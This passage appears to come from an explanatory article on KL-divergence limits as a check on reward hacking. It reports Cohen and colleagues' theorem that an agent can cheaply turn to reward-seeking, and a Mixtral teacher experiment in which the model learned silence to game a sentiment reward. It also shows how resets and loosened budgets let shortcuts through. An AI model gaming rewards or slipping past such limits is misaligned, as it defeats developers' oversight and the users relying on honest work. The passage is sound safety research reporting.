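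The proof pairs each explanation of human behavior with an altered copy that makes the same predictions until the new event, then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the copy is less likely only because its program is longer. If it needs 30 more bits, the imitator must give it at least about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore switch to reward-seeking while adding only about 30 bits, or 21 nats, to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues afterward.

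On the grid, the event might be the first day on which demand passes some round number. The imitator's training data doesn't show how engineers behave on such a day, so it assigns some probability to their doing something strange. Simple events stop being new as they appear in additional training data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the events that are still new become more complex extremely slowly.

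The theorem describes an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. It also matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is clever enough to achieve it. To test whether part of the argument applies to real systems, the researchers trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, according to a small sentiment model. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the starting point for the teacher. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

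With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few turns, because the original Mixtral model also predicts more empty messages once a conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward silence with moderate success. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat version's 85% of the time.

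A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event routine even if its starting probability was only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so the trained model was probably much further from human behavior than its KL suggested. Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget did not make empty replies rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it made them more common. The KL per token can therefore be small even when behavior over a long task has changed a lot.

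The experiment supports the idea that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple pattern unlike human behavior while adding little KL divergence. The theorem also requires that the most rewarding behavior is generally simple, which the experiment does not show. The researchers acknowledge this gap, and they tested only one kind of conversation.

The proposed alternative is to stay close to a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

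As long as the set contains the correct explanation, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted person would. Any KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct explanation stays in the set with high probability if the set is broad enough. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. The agent might also need help often. They expect a limit of this kind to rule out some of what a superhuman system could do, and describe the likely result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance."

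### What the limit costs in capability

How far training must move a model depends on how often the starting model already succeeds. If half of its attempts pass, reaching a 100% pass rate requires a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats. If one in a million passes, it requires 13.8 nats, and a limit of 10 nats caps the success rate at about 76%. If one in a billion passes, the same limit caps it at about 52%. Long tasks add to the divergence because the KL of each step counts toward the total.

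Some tasks can be learned without moving the model far. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares KL budgets on ten sets of simulated control tasks. On most sets, raising the budget left performance flat or reduced it. A larger budget helped only on a puzzle with many more possible states. Stopping at the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured also sacrifices no true quality, since further optimization makes the model worse.

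In other cases, the limit blocks real improvement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a stronger KL penalty increases safety but reduces exploration, because it discourages good and bad changes alike. Its method instead suppresses the updates for which the reward model is least reliable. Ackermann and colleagues steer training toward regions where a small change to the model barely changes its score, on the theory that sudden peaks in the score are often errors. Their method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, but it does not protect against scores that are wrong over a broad region.

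Developers also have a good reason to loosen the limit when a check is accurate. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem rarely matches the answer key, so keeping the model near its starting point mainly slows learning. This reason is weaker for software agents, whose tests may be just as automatic but can miss insecure code or damage outside the task. A developer who treats all verifiable rewards alike could remove the penalty on the tasks where the reward misses the most.

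Another way to loosen the limit is to reset the reference model periodically by replacing it with the current model. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved results and kept the reward model more accurate. But the limit then applies only to movement since the last reset, so small permitted moves can add up to a change of any size.

Developers have the most reason to loosen the limit on hard tasks, where it gives little protection against shortcuts. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, 9.9 honest plans and 30 harmful shortcuts pass on the hard task. Moving the model entirely to the honest successes takes about 6.9 nats of KL divergence, while moving it entirely to the successful shortcuts takes only 5.8. Any limit loose enough for the model to succeed honestly and reliably therefore also lets it cheat reliably.

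The penalty does not favor the honest plans either. If each plan always passes or always fails, the ideal solution makes every passing plan more likely by the same factor. Harmful plans therefore remain 75% of passing plans at any β, and raising β only increases the share of plans that fail.
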